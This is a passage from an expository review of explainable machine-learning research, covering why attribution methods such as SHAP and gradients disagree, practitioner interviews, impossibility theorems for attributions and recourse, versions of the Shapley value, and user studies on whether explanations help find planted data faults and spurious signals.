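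### Whether the methods answer different questions

Two explanations that disagree might both be correct. In the example, the SHAP scores explain why the applicant scored seven points below average, while the Gradient × Input scores show how his own score of seven adds up from zero. His two years of credit history added four points to his score but left him six points behind the average applicant, who has five years. The difference comes entirely from the baseline, because for a linear formula Gradient × Input gives the same scores as SHAP with a baseline of zero for every feature.

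Krishna and colleagues' results suggest that much of the disagreement between gradient methods arises because the methods describe different things. They found that the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. Both describe how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Gradient × Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, which multiplies a feature's distance from a baseline by the average gradient between the baseline and the input. Both describe how much each feature contributed to the output. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed.

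The pattern held even for logistic regression, which puts a weighted sum through a fixed curve. Its gradient is easy to calculate exactly, so errors in the explanations are an unlikely cause. A feature with a large weight contributes nothing if its value is zero, and this alone can make a ranking by sensitivity differ from a ranking by contribution.

It is harder to tell how much of the remaining disagreement has this cause. On both tabular datasets, disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models may be harder to explain accurately, so that different methods make different errors. But correct answers to different questions can also diverge more in a complex model. If the output curves sharply, its slope at the applicant's income may be very different from its average slope between the baseline and that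 income. Measures of agreement can't distinguish these possibilities, because they compare explanations with each other and not with the model.

One participant chose according to the purpose, preferring one explanation for a comparison with "some baseline individual state" and the other for the model's immediate local behaviour. Most others had little reason to do this, because the task did not specify what the explanation would be used for. The experiment therefore shows which methods people prefer by default, but not whether they would choose badly if they knew what the recipient needed.

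Settling a disagreement by taking the better-documented method is a bigger problem if the methods answer different questions, because the practitioner is then choosing a question by how well its method is documented. Averaging the two explanations would be no better. In the example, the average score for credit history is −1, which is neither its contribution to the total nor its effect on the gap from the average applicant.

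### Goals and satisfaction in interviews

Interviews with people who explain language-processing models found less satisfaction than Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey did. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people, about two-thirds of them from industry. All had used SHAP or LIME. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their goals.

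This is compatible with the finding that explanations helped 26 of 34 respondents, because an attribution may help an engineer form a suspicion without being enough to find the fault. The two groups also had different tasks. In addition, Dhaini and colleagues approached 94 people for their 15 interviews, so those who agreed may have had unusually strong views.

Thirteen of the 15 interviewees wanted explanations at least partly to justify the model's outputs, for instance to gain users' trust or comply with regulations. Some also wanted to debug the model. Dhaini and colleagues infer from the popularity of attribution methods that their interviewees cared most about how each feature contributes to an output. This is doubtful, because people may use attributions when they have nothing more suitable. One interviewee, a university researcher, said that a useful explanation might point out "data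 samples that influence wrong decisions". That requires a method that ranks training examples by their influence on the output, but the researcher used attributions and explainable word embeddings (numerical representations of words that people can interpret), which don't do this.

The interviewees also had trouble passing explanations on, for two reasons that a more faithful attribution would not fix. Explanations that were meaningful to them could be unclear to project partners and clients, and an engineer explaining a model of medical texts might not know enough medicine to tell whether the highlighted words made sense.

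Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*. The practitioners often used SHAP and LIME to understand how their models worked, but typically tailored their approach to the needs of particular stakeholders. A company's frequent use of SHAP therefore doesn't prove that it gives SHAP scores to everyone. The practitioners also complained about the lack of standard approaches and the difficulty of communicating with people who had no technical background.

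An earlier study, *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020), suggests that colleagues are important recipients of explanations too. It draws on interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies and distinguishes between people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use them. Explanations helped these groups compare their understanding of a model and build trust in it and in each other. Popularity may be a sensible reason to choose a method for discussing a model with colleagues, because they are more likely to know how to read the result. It is a weaker reason when the recipient is a customer who has never seen a SHAP score.

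Hong and colleagues also found that people's tasks changed between planning, building and deploying a model. A team with a clear purpose at each stage may therefore still use the wrong explanation if it reuses one from an earlier stage. A plot that helped a builder find faults might not help a user decide when to override the finished model.

Goals also depend on the industry. Only three of the 34 respondents to Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey mentioned compliance, but most of the 34 were academics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Practitioners' Perspectives on AI Model Quality*, interviewed 15 practitioners in industry, and two who worked on financial fraud gave explainability the highest rating. They needed to show why their system had flagged a transaction. Across all 15 interviewees, ratings of explainability ranged from unimportant to critical.

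Wang and colleagues conclude that practitioners once used explanations mainly to maintain their models but now consider users' trust equally important. When they surveyed 50 practitioners to test this conclusion, average agreement was 4.18 out of 5. But the survey item combined several claims, including that explanations help with maintenance and that they foster trust. A respondent could agree with those while having no opinion about whether priorities had changed. The result confirms that practitioners consider both goals important, but it is weak evidence of a shift.

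### Whether unclear purposes cause poor choices

Unclear purposes are a plausible cause of mismatches, because someone who doesn't know what the recipient needs has no reason to reject the most convenient method. Fifteen of Moshkovitz and colleagues' respondents had trouble understanding results or explaining them to end users. Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute this to explanations being produced without a clear idea of who they are for. This is their interpretation, since the respondents reported only the difficulty.

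The respondents named almost two goals each on average, but some of these goals are too vague to guide the choice of a method. "Enhancing trust" could mean getting a doctor to follow the model more often, recognise its mistakes or agree to its installation. An attribution might persuade the doctor to agree to the installation but be useless for recognising mistakes. A survey that offers such goals as answers cannot show whether a respondent has thought about what the recipient of the explanation needs.

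*From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), an interview study of 18 practitioners who work with text data at one large technology company, comes closer to identifying causes. The practitioners' difficulties stemmed partly from how they had formulated the problem, which fits the idea that unclear purposes do harm. According to the study, other causes were the social nature of the work and the lack of standard practices across teams. Because the study covers only one company, it cannot compare practitioners under different organisational conditions, so it cannot show how much each cause contributed.

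More direct evidence points to the availability of tools as a cause. Eighteen of Moshkovitz and colleagues' 34 respondents cited ease of implementation or documentation, and one of Krishna and colleagues' participants favoured LIME and SHAP because of their "well documented packages". Some of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees complained that developers had stopped maintaining the software for certain methods. These answers all concern the choice of a particular technique. Convenience may also explain why people choose attributions over counterfactuals, but none of these studies examined that choice.

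Convenience can cause a mismatch even when the purpose is clear. The university researcher who wanted to find influential training examples had described that need precisely, but attributions may have been the only practical option because ranking training points for a large language model can take a lot of computation. Ten of the 34 survey respondents reported difficulties with computing resources or data.

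Orders from management could have a similar effect. Bhatt and colleagues spoke to a research scientist whose superiors had promoted explainability, and seven of Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees described explainability as a main requirement of their work. A manager who demands explanations without saying what they are for leaves the purpose unclear, and even when the manager names the purpose, a one-week deadline gives practitioners a reason to use whatever method is available. Neither Moshkovitz and colleagues nor Krishna and colleagues report whether their participants were following orders.

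The methods and evidence that researchers publish also limit the choice, but this effect is difficult to separate from the other causes. A practitioner may use SHAP because researchers have published few usable alternatives, or because nobody has shown which of the many alternatives works for the task. The scarcity of user studies makes the second explanation more likely. In that case, a practitioner who knows exactly what the recipient needs could still choose badly, because there is little evidence about which method provides it.

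Practitioners may also choose a method first and derive the purpose from it. Someone may run SHAP because it is already installed, find the plot interesting and later describe the goal as understanding patterns in the data. Moshkovitz and colleagues could not detect this in their survey because they asked about the goal and the method together, after respondents had chosen a method.

None of these studies separates the possible causes. Moshkovitz and colleagues publish only totals, but they could take a first step by checking in their existing data whether people with different goals used different methods. If people who wanted to debug a model used the same mix of methods as people who wanted to increase trust, that would suggest that goals have little influence on the choice, though it would not show why.

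Researchers could also compare the practitioners in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* who tailored their explanations with colleagues who gave everyone SHAP scores. This could show whether those who tailored them had clearer purposes or just more time and better tools.

An experiment would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could give practitioners the same model and the same recipient, and ask a randomly chosen half to write down what the recipient must be able to do. Within each half, some practitioners would get software in which only SHAP is convenient, and the rest would get software in which counterfactuals and training-point rankings are just as easy to produce. If an unclear purpose is the main cause of poor choices, writing it down should improve the choices of people who have the full set of tools. If convenience is the main cause, the full set should help even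 those who wrote nothing down. If only practitioners with both a written purpose and the full set choose well, asking organisations to clarify their purposes would achieve little without also giving them better software.

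## Mathematical results on which questions a method can answer

Some mismatches would occur whatever the practitioner's reasons for choosing a method, because the number it computes doesn't contain the information the recipient needs. For example, suppose two models, f(x) = 3x − 2x² and g(x) = x, are each explained at an input of 1 with a baseline of 0. Because each model has only one feature, that feature's Shapley value is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, which is 1 for both models. But if the feature rises from 1 to 1.1, the output of f falls to 0.88, while the output of g rises to 1.1. Someone who wants a higher output would need to lower the feature in f but raise it in g, and can't tell which from the Shapley value alone.

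The score is correct in both cases, but it doesn't measure the effect of a further change. The gradient distinguishes the models here, since it is −1 for f and 1 for g, but it is only reliable for small changes. At x = 0.5 the gradient of f is 1, yet raising the feature to 1.5 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

### Attributions and random guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) generalizes this example to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

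The class of possible models must also be rich enough that, for any model in it, the class contains models that behave the same way near the feature's current value and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Finally, the baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly, and answers by applying some rule to the scores. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a rising model, and specificity is the probability that it correctly identifies a falling one. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each on the model for which the rule does worst, and prove that for every rule

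specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 without using the scores. Therefore, no rule can guarantee better results than guessing unless the user knows more about the model.

The proof relies on the fact that a model's behaviour near the input does not restrict its output at the baseline. Suppose a model behaves like g near 1, where its output is 1 and rising. If its output at the baseline is 6, the feature's score is 1 − 6 = −5. If its output at the baseline is −4, the score is 5. A model with any given behaviour near the input can have any score, so some rising model and some falling model have the same score. A rule that answers "rising" with probability p for that score is right with probability p about the rising model and 1 − p about the falling one, and these add up to 1. With more features, the same argument works for models that depend on only one feature,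 because completeness and linearity then determine that feature's score.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two purposes. For recourse, a person needs to know whether to raise or lower a feature. To find a spurious signal, an engineer needs to know whether the output responds to a feature at all, and it can respond even when the feature's score is zero.

They cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who concluded from Shapley values close to zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because the proof requires a feature with more than a few possible values, and a criterion can only be applied or dropped. The inference is still unsafe, because a Shapley value is an average. A criterion that raises the measure when applied alone, and lowers it by the same amount when combined with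 another criterion, can have a Shapley value of zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise practitioners to define the task and then query the model directly. To find out whether a small increase helps in the opening example, one can simply calculate f(1.1). For spurious signals, they propose trying random values of the feature and flagging it if the output changes by more than a chosen amount ε. This never produces a false alarm, and after n tries it detects a real effect with probability

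1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the range over which the feature varies and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. If L is 1, the range is 5% and a change of 1% in the output matters, five tries give a probability of 92%. The cost grows exponentially when several features vary together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability above 90% requires about 20,000 evaluations.

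This is practical for an engineer with a small model. A rejected loan applicant usually cannot query the lender's model, so the lender would have to query it for her.

### Recourse and consistent advice

People who want recourse may also expect similar applicants to get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that no attribution method can guarantee both recourse and robustness for every model. An attribution provides recourse if changing the features in the direction of the scores, by no more than the person can manage, leads to a good enough outcome. It is robust if it is continuous, so the scores never jump when the input changes slightly. For almost any definition of a good enough outcome that depends on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution has both properties.

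The model f(x) = x² shows why. Suppose people can move x by up to 2 and want to raise the output by at least 1. A person at x = 1 has to move right, because even the largest move left, to −1, leaves the output unchanged. Everyone else above 0.75 also has to move right, while everyone below −0.75 has to move left. Between these points, both directions work. An attribution that provides recourse must be positive above 0.75 and negative below −0.75, so a continuous one must be zero somewhere in between. A person at that point could reach the goal by moving either way, but a score of zero doesn't indicate a direction.

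Fokkema and colleagues illustrate this with a website that rejects profile pictures when the person and the background are too similar in brightness. The user can fix the picture by darkening or lightening the background. If the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero for every pixel, although either change would work. On one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods all produced flat saliency maps that did not show the user how to change the picture.

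The closest counterfactual always provides recourse if any is within reach, so for some models its advice must change abruptly between similar applicants. If a model rejects everyone inside a circle, an applicant just left of the centre is advised to move left, while a nearly identical applicant just right of it is advised to move right. Both can succeed by following their advice. Fokkema and colleagues therefore prioritise recourse over robustness and suggest showing people several options.

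The jump is a bigger problem for an auditor who compares explanations to check that a lender treats similar applicants alike. The auditor could mistake opposite advice for unequal treatment, even though the lender refused both applicants and both had the same options. The conflict disappears for some simple models. If applicants can change any feature, and every mixture of two acceptable applications is also acceptable, the closest counterfactual changes without jumps. The lender's formula in the loan example meets the second condition because it is linear.

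A counterfactual may also no longer apply once a person has acted on it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who would get a loan if she had $14,000. By the time she has saved the money, she is 34 and earns more. The counterfactual guarantees approval only for the exact case it describes, so she can't tell whether her new age and income, or saving more than $14,000, would change the result.

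Günther and colleagues propose that lenders add this information in an "explanation card". One of their cards, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to save 100 marks. It adds that saving more is fine but opening a checking account could invalidate the advice. The lender can supply these limits because it has access to the model.

### Two versions of the Shapley value

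Shapley values also depend on what the calculation does with features whose values it treats as unknown. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, compare two approaches. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The observational version, which other researchers call conditional, uses only values that fit what is known:

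interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

observational: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose a model's output is x₁, and the data contains a second feature, x₂, that is an exact copy of x₁. Both have an average of 0, and the input is (1, 1). The interventional and observational versions differ when only x₂ is known. The interventional version fills in x₁ from the whole population, so the average output is 0. The observational version fills in x₁ from cases where x₂ is 1, so x₁ is also 1 and the output is 1.

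| Version | v(nothing) | v(x₁) | v(x₂) | v(both) | Scores for (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Observational | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

An auditor who takes the observational score to mean that the model uses x₂ would blame a feature that the model ignores. But the interventional score of 0 doesn't show that decisions are unrelated to x₂. If x₂ were a protected characteristic, the model's decisions would still differ according to it, through x₁. Chen and colleagues suggest that observational scores could help detect this indirect dependence, though they note that ordinary correlation analysis could too.

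The interventional version has a different weakness, because it evaluates the model on combinations that never occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = 0. A second model, 6x₁ − 5x₂, gives the same output as the first for every real person, because each person's two features are equal. Its interventional scores at (1, 1) are 6 and −5, while its observational scores are both still 0.5. An engineer who wants to know what could go wrong if the two features ever differed needs the interventional scores, but they are misleading for an analyst who only wants to know which features carry information about the outcome.

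Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on about 25,000 Americans. They trained a linear model that used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index was not in the model, but it received observational credit because it is correlated with features the model used.

They then tested the two versions for different purposes. For loans, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This nearly follows from the definitions, because in a linear model a feature's interventional score is exactly the change in the prediction when that feature is set to its average. They also did not check whether applicants could make these changes, so the test shows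 that interventional scores describe the model better, but not that they are good advice.

Chen and colleagues used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional ranking because it also assigned importance to genes the model had left out. Switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes also improved the interventional ranking, so an analyst can sometimes solve the problem by choosing a different model.

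Neither version accounts for what causes what, which matters if a person's action changes several features at once. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduces a third version that does. In the example, x₂ gets half the credit if changing x₂ would change x₁, and none if x₁ determines x₂ or something else determines both. This version is more relevant to recourse, but using it requires knowing the causal structure.

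Researchers have not agreed on one version. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops methods for the observational version but warns against treating it as the only defensible one. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), every attribution method depends on assumptions of this kind, and practitioners should report them alongside the scores. If a practitioner reports only "SHAP values", an auditor cannot tell what a score of zero means.

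When features are correlated, retraining a model can also change its explanations. One version may use x₁ and the next x₂, which switches the interventional scores from (1, 0) to (0, 1). *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports unstable rankings of this kind in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommends averaging over many retrained models. The figure needs independent confirmation, particularly because the paper misstates Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Averaging would suit the biologist but would be wrong for a borrower who wants to know why the lender refused her, because only one of those models made the decision.

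### Worst cases and typical models

A guarantee that must hold for every model fails if there is a single bad pair. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem therefore does not rule out that attributions work well on most models people train in practice.

They respond partly by calculating how often the sign of the score is wrong for families of simple curves, such as ax² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At an input of 1, the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline has mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1. The slope and the score have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for such families between a quarter and a half, but it can be lower when the baseline's mean is not zero. If the baseline is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, the rate is 15%.

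They also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores predicted what happened when a feature changed by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

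These results are good evidence that the theorem matters in practice, but the test of recourse was harsh because it used only the size and sign of a score, which would fail even for a linear model. The refused borrower in the loan example has a score of −1 for both income and debt, though she needs more income and less debt. Dividing each score by her difference from the average gives the correct direction for both. The experiment shows that people should not read a direction from the sign alone, but not how well they could do if they also used the difference from the baseline.

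Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average, which fits this interpretation. A feature can't be below its minimum, so with that baseline the sign of the score always gives the right direction in a linear model. But the method's performance was often close to guessing with either baseline, so the missing distance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

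In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the negative results beyond complete and linear attributions. They start with all the models in a class that would have produced the observed prediction, then keep only those that would also have produced the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set has lower Rademacher complexity than the first, meaning that it is less able to fit random labels. Rademacher complexity is a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is.

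By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The SHAP scores at an input depend only on the average output and the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can produce the required outputs at those points and still fit any labels elsewhere. SHAP becomes informative if the recipient knows that the tree's depth is below some limit. Similarly, counterfactuals are uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but informative if the output cannot change too quickly.

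Unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability, recipients of a local explanation cannot draw conclusions about other inputs. Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations are "meaningless" without that assurance, which is too strong for some purposes. SHAP scores still correctly divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and a counterfactual still identifies one change that would alter the outcome. The result also depends on what recipients already know. An engineer who knows that the model is a decision tree with only three levels may be able to infer something about other cases from an explanation, while a customer given the same explanation cannot.

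*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions fail even for some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

Günther and colleagues (2026) show how to check whether a SHAP explanation supports a particular conclusion. In their example, a doctor sees a plot in which patients' SHAP scores for age rise with age, and infers that the predicted risk of heart disease does too. But for one patient, the predicted risk falls when only age increases, because the scores for other features, such as chest pain during exercise, may also change. The proposed card varies the ages of the 50 most similar patients and plots the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. If these limits are far apart, the doctor knows not to draw the conclusion. The check amounts to the direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and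 it provides most of the answer to the doctor's question.

Attributions may still be useful for suggesting hypotheses, and none of these theorems rules that out. If a saliency map highlights a watermark on an X-ray, an engineer can remove the watermark and see whether the prediction changes. Her conclusion then rests on the test, not on the map. Her question is also closer to the one attributions answer, because she is comparing the image with a version without the watermark.

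An engineer may miss features that matter if she never tests those with low scores. She can test all of them if there are only ten, but with thousands of pixels she needs a ranking, which will save her time only if it is better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues' results for images are discouraging about whether it is, though they tested small changes to single pixels, and an engineer would usually remove a whole object.

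## Experiments on explanations used for debugging

Even an unreliable explanation could help an engineer who notices something odd in it and investigates. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether people notice such oddities. They planted faults in a dataset and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model trained on it.

The data came from the 1994 American census, and the model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants used a generalized additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that computes one function for each feature and adds up the results, so a user can plot each function separately. The other five had SHAP scores for a model built from many decision trees. Kaur and colleagues chose the problems after interviewing six data scientists about their daily work.

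| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced the ages of 10% of high earners with 38, the average age | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Used three names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, as a category and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
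| Outdated data | Asked whether the model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model based on 20 misclassified people | 8 of 11 |

These counts are generous because any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing, and the questions directed participants to the affected features, for instance by asking how age was related to income. An engineer at work would not get these hints. The two highest counts are also for problems that people could recognise without an explanation, since anyone told that a model learned from 1994 data can guess that it may be out of date.

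The explanations contained evidence of the missing values. The plot for age had a spike at 38, which was faithful because the model did predict higher incomes at that age. One participant saw the spike, didn't know the reason for it, and concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Another compared average ages, found that they matched the SHAP scores, and was satisfied. But the averages and the scores came from the same corrupted data, so their agreement was no evidence that the data was sound.

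For other faults, inspecting the data would have been more direct than explaining the model. A list of the job categories would have immediately shown the three names for federal employees. A ranking of features by importance can even hide redundant features, because the model may split its reliance between the two versions of education, making each seem less important.

Participants nevertheless rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Some trusted the tools because they were popular or publicly available. One said that a public tool "must be doing something right", and another admitted to not fully understanding SHAP values but assumed the software showed them for a reason. Popularity was also a common reason for choosing a method in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, so it may influence which explanation people pick and how carefully they read it.

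### Nonsensical explanations

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real explanations. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important.

People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were about as confident in the explanations as the other participants, and did not differ significantly in how often they voiced suspicions or how ready they thought the model was for deployment. Across all groups, about two-thirds gave the model a favourable deployment rating. One participant explained a nonsensical SHAP chart with a story about education, marriage and income that "makes actual sense".

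Many participants did not know what the charts showed. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score axis on the chart for a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. GAM users answered factual questions about their charts more accurately than SHAP users. Participants with more machine learning experience were more reluctant to deploy the model.

The survey shows that people often overlooked faults while using these tools. It had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that they would have found more faults without the tools.

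### Settling for a plausible answer

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added such a group. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to one of five versions of the income task and asked each five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. Two groups had static charts, and two had interactive tools that let them edit a person's features and see how the prediction changed.

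| Group | Average time (minutes) | Correct answers | Mental effort (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 | 59% | 4.2 |
| GAM charts | 3.9 | 44% | 3.3 |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 | 42% | 3.5 |
| Explanation Dashboard (interactive) | 3.3 | 41% | 4.5 |
| What-If Tool (interactive) | 4.6 | 42% | 4.7 |

Kaur and colleagues attribute the difference to satisficing, which means settling for an answer that seems good enough. People see a plausible answer in a chart at once, so they stop looking. The researchers had hoped interactive tools would encourage more careful thought, but the tools took more effort to use than the static charts and did not improve accuracy.

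The answer totals are limited evidence of satisficing because they also fit careless clicking. Each question had two correct options and three designed to be plausible but wrong, so someone choosing at random would get 40% right and pick a plausible but wrong option 60% of the time. The four groups with tools got 41–44% right and picked a plausible but wrong option in 60% of their answers. However, Kaur and colleagues report that people who picked one of these wrong options mostly chose the one that looked most obvious on the chart, which supports their interpretation.

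The difference in time comes partly from the design, since the first group had to write or find code to produce any chart. That group also had code for ranking features and a link to software for explaining single predictions. The experiment therefore compares ready-made explanations with ones people had to assemble themselves. Assembling an explanation may make people think about what they want to know, which would explain why the first group did better.

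### Models that rely on a known signal

In the income task, the screen often showed evidence of a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* whether explanations contain such evidence when nobody knows what the fault is. They trained image classifiers to rely on a spurious signal they had chosen, so they knew which signal the explanations should reveal.

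One task was to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of one class, children before puberty, and trained a neural network on the altered set. In other versions, they added a striped pattern or blurred the background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score:

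spurious score = P[ f(x with signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

Here f(x) is the class the model predicts for an image x without the signal, and j is the class that had the signal in training. If the model places 100 X-rays in classes other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 90 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all of them.

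They then compared saliency maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, which is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5–0.7 as moderate. The table gives the results for hand X-rays, with maps based on the plain gradient.

| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model on an image with the signal, and an ideal map that highlights only the signal | 0.65 | 0.21 |
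| Unknown signal | Spurious and normal models on an image without the signal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models on an image with the signal | 0.51 | 0.48 |

A high value is good for the first measure and bad for the other two. The maps highlighted the tag fairly well but not the blur, even though the spurious models relied on both.

A highlighted tag is still weak evidence that the model relies on it, because the maps also tended to highlight the tag for normal models. On the dog photographs, the gradient map resembled the ideal map slightly more for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude, wrongly, that a normal model relied on it.

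Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second measure that the maps do not reveal an unknown signal, but their figures are ambiguous. A similarity of 0.37 is weak by their own rule, so the spurious model's maps did look different from the normal model's. However, separately trained networks may produce different maps for many reasons, and an engineer usually has no normal model for comparison. Even if she noticed a difference, she could not tell from it that a hospital tag was the cause.

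A better argument for the conclusion comes from how people use these methods. A saliency map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. TCAV, the concept-based method in the study, tests only the concepts that someone supplies. When the researchers supplied the spurious signal as a concept, TCAV detected the model's reliance on the tag and the stripe but not on the blur. When they supplied only the bones that a radiologist would inspect, TCAV's results for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly.

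Training-point rankings have the same limitation. For an X-ray with a tag, the spurious model's most influential training images also tended to have tags. The engineer has to pick a tagged X-ray and then notice the tags in the top images. If she doesn't, the ranking may reassure her, because the top images mostly belong to the same class as the X-ray, as they would if the model had learned to recognise the bones.

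### Confirming and discovering

"Debugging" therefore covers two purposes. An engineer who suspects the hospital tag wants to confirm that the model relies on it, while an engineer who suspects nothing wants to find out whether anything is wrong. A method that works for the first purpose can fail for the second.

Adebayo and colleagues tested both purposes in a study of 200 people. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and did not warn the others. The table gives the median ratings.

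| Explanation | Normal model, blind | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, blind | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad saliency maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led the blind participants to reject the spurious model, but those who saw explanations were more cautious about it than people who saw only predictions, with a median of 3 instead of 4. Participants shown training-point rankings were just as cautious about the normal model, so the rankings did not help them tell the two models apart. Among the warned participants, only those shown TCAV rejected the spurious model.

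The warning gave participants a definite thing to check, so it helps test whether unclear purposes cause poor results. It lowered the median rating of the spurious model for only one of the three methods, which suggests that a clear purpose is not enough if the method is hard to use for that purpose. The study can't show whether the warned participants would have chosen TCAV themselves, because the researchers assigned the methods. Only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 99 had limited or no familiarity with the field, so professional engineers might have done better.

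The distinction also explains some earlier successes. Adebayo and colleagues note that their 2020 study found attributions effective at identifying spurious signals, but that it assumed the engineer already knew about the fault.

When an engineer does suspect that a model relies on a particular signal, she may be able to query the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise. The spurious score is such a query, and Adebayo and colleagues used it as the standard for judging the explanations. An explanation is more useful for confirming a suspicion when the engineer can't easily add or remove the signal, such as the traces a particular type of scanner leaves in an image.

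### Evidence that people cannot see

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) disputes the finding that explanations fail to reveal unknown signals. It shows that Adebayo and colleagues' measures are hard to interpret. Their measure for unknown signals gave almost the same value for artificially constructed ideal saliency maps and maps of pure noise (0.991 and 0.996).

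Their alternative replaces the engineer with a classifier. For each of three signals (a small square, a stripe, and noise across the whole image), they trained 100 models that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier to tell which kind an explanation came from, and tested it on the other 30. The classifier's accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would achieve 50%.

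| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients saliency maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Training-point rankings | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concept-based explanations | 71–74% | 57–72% |

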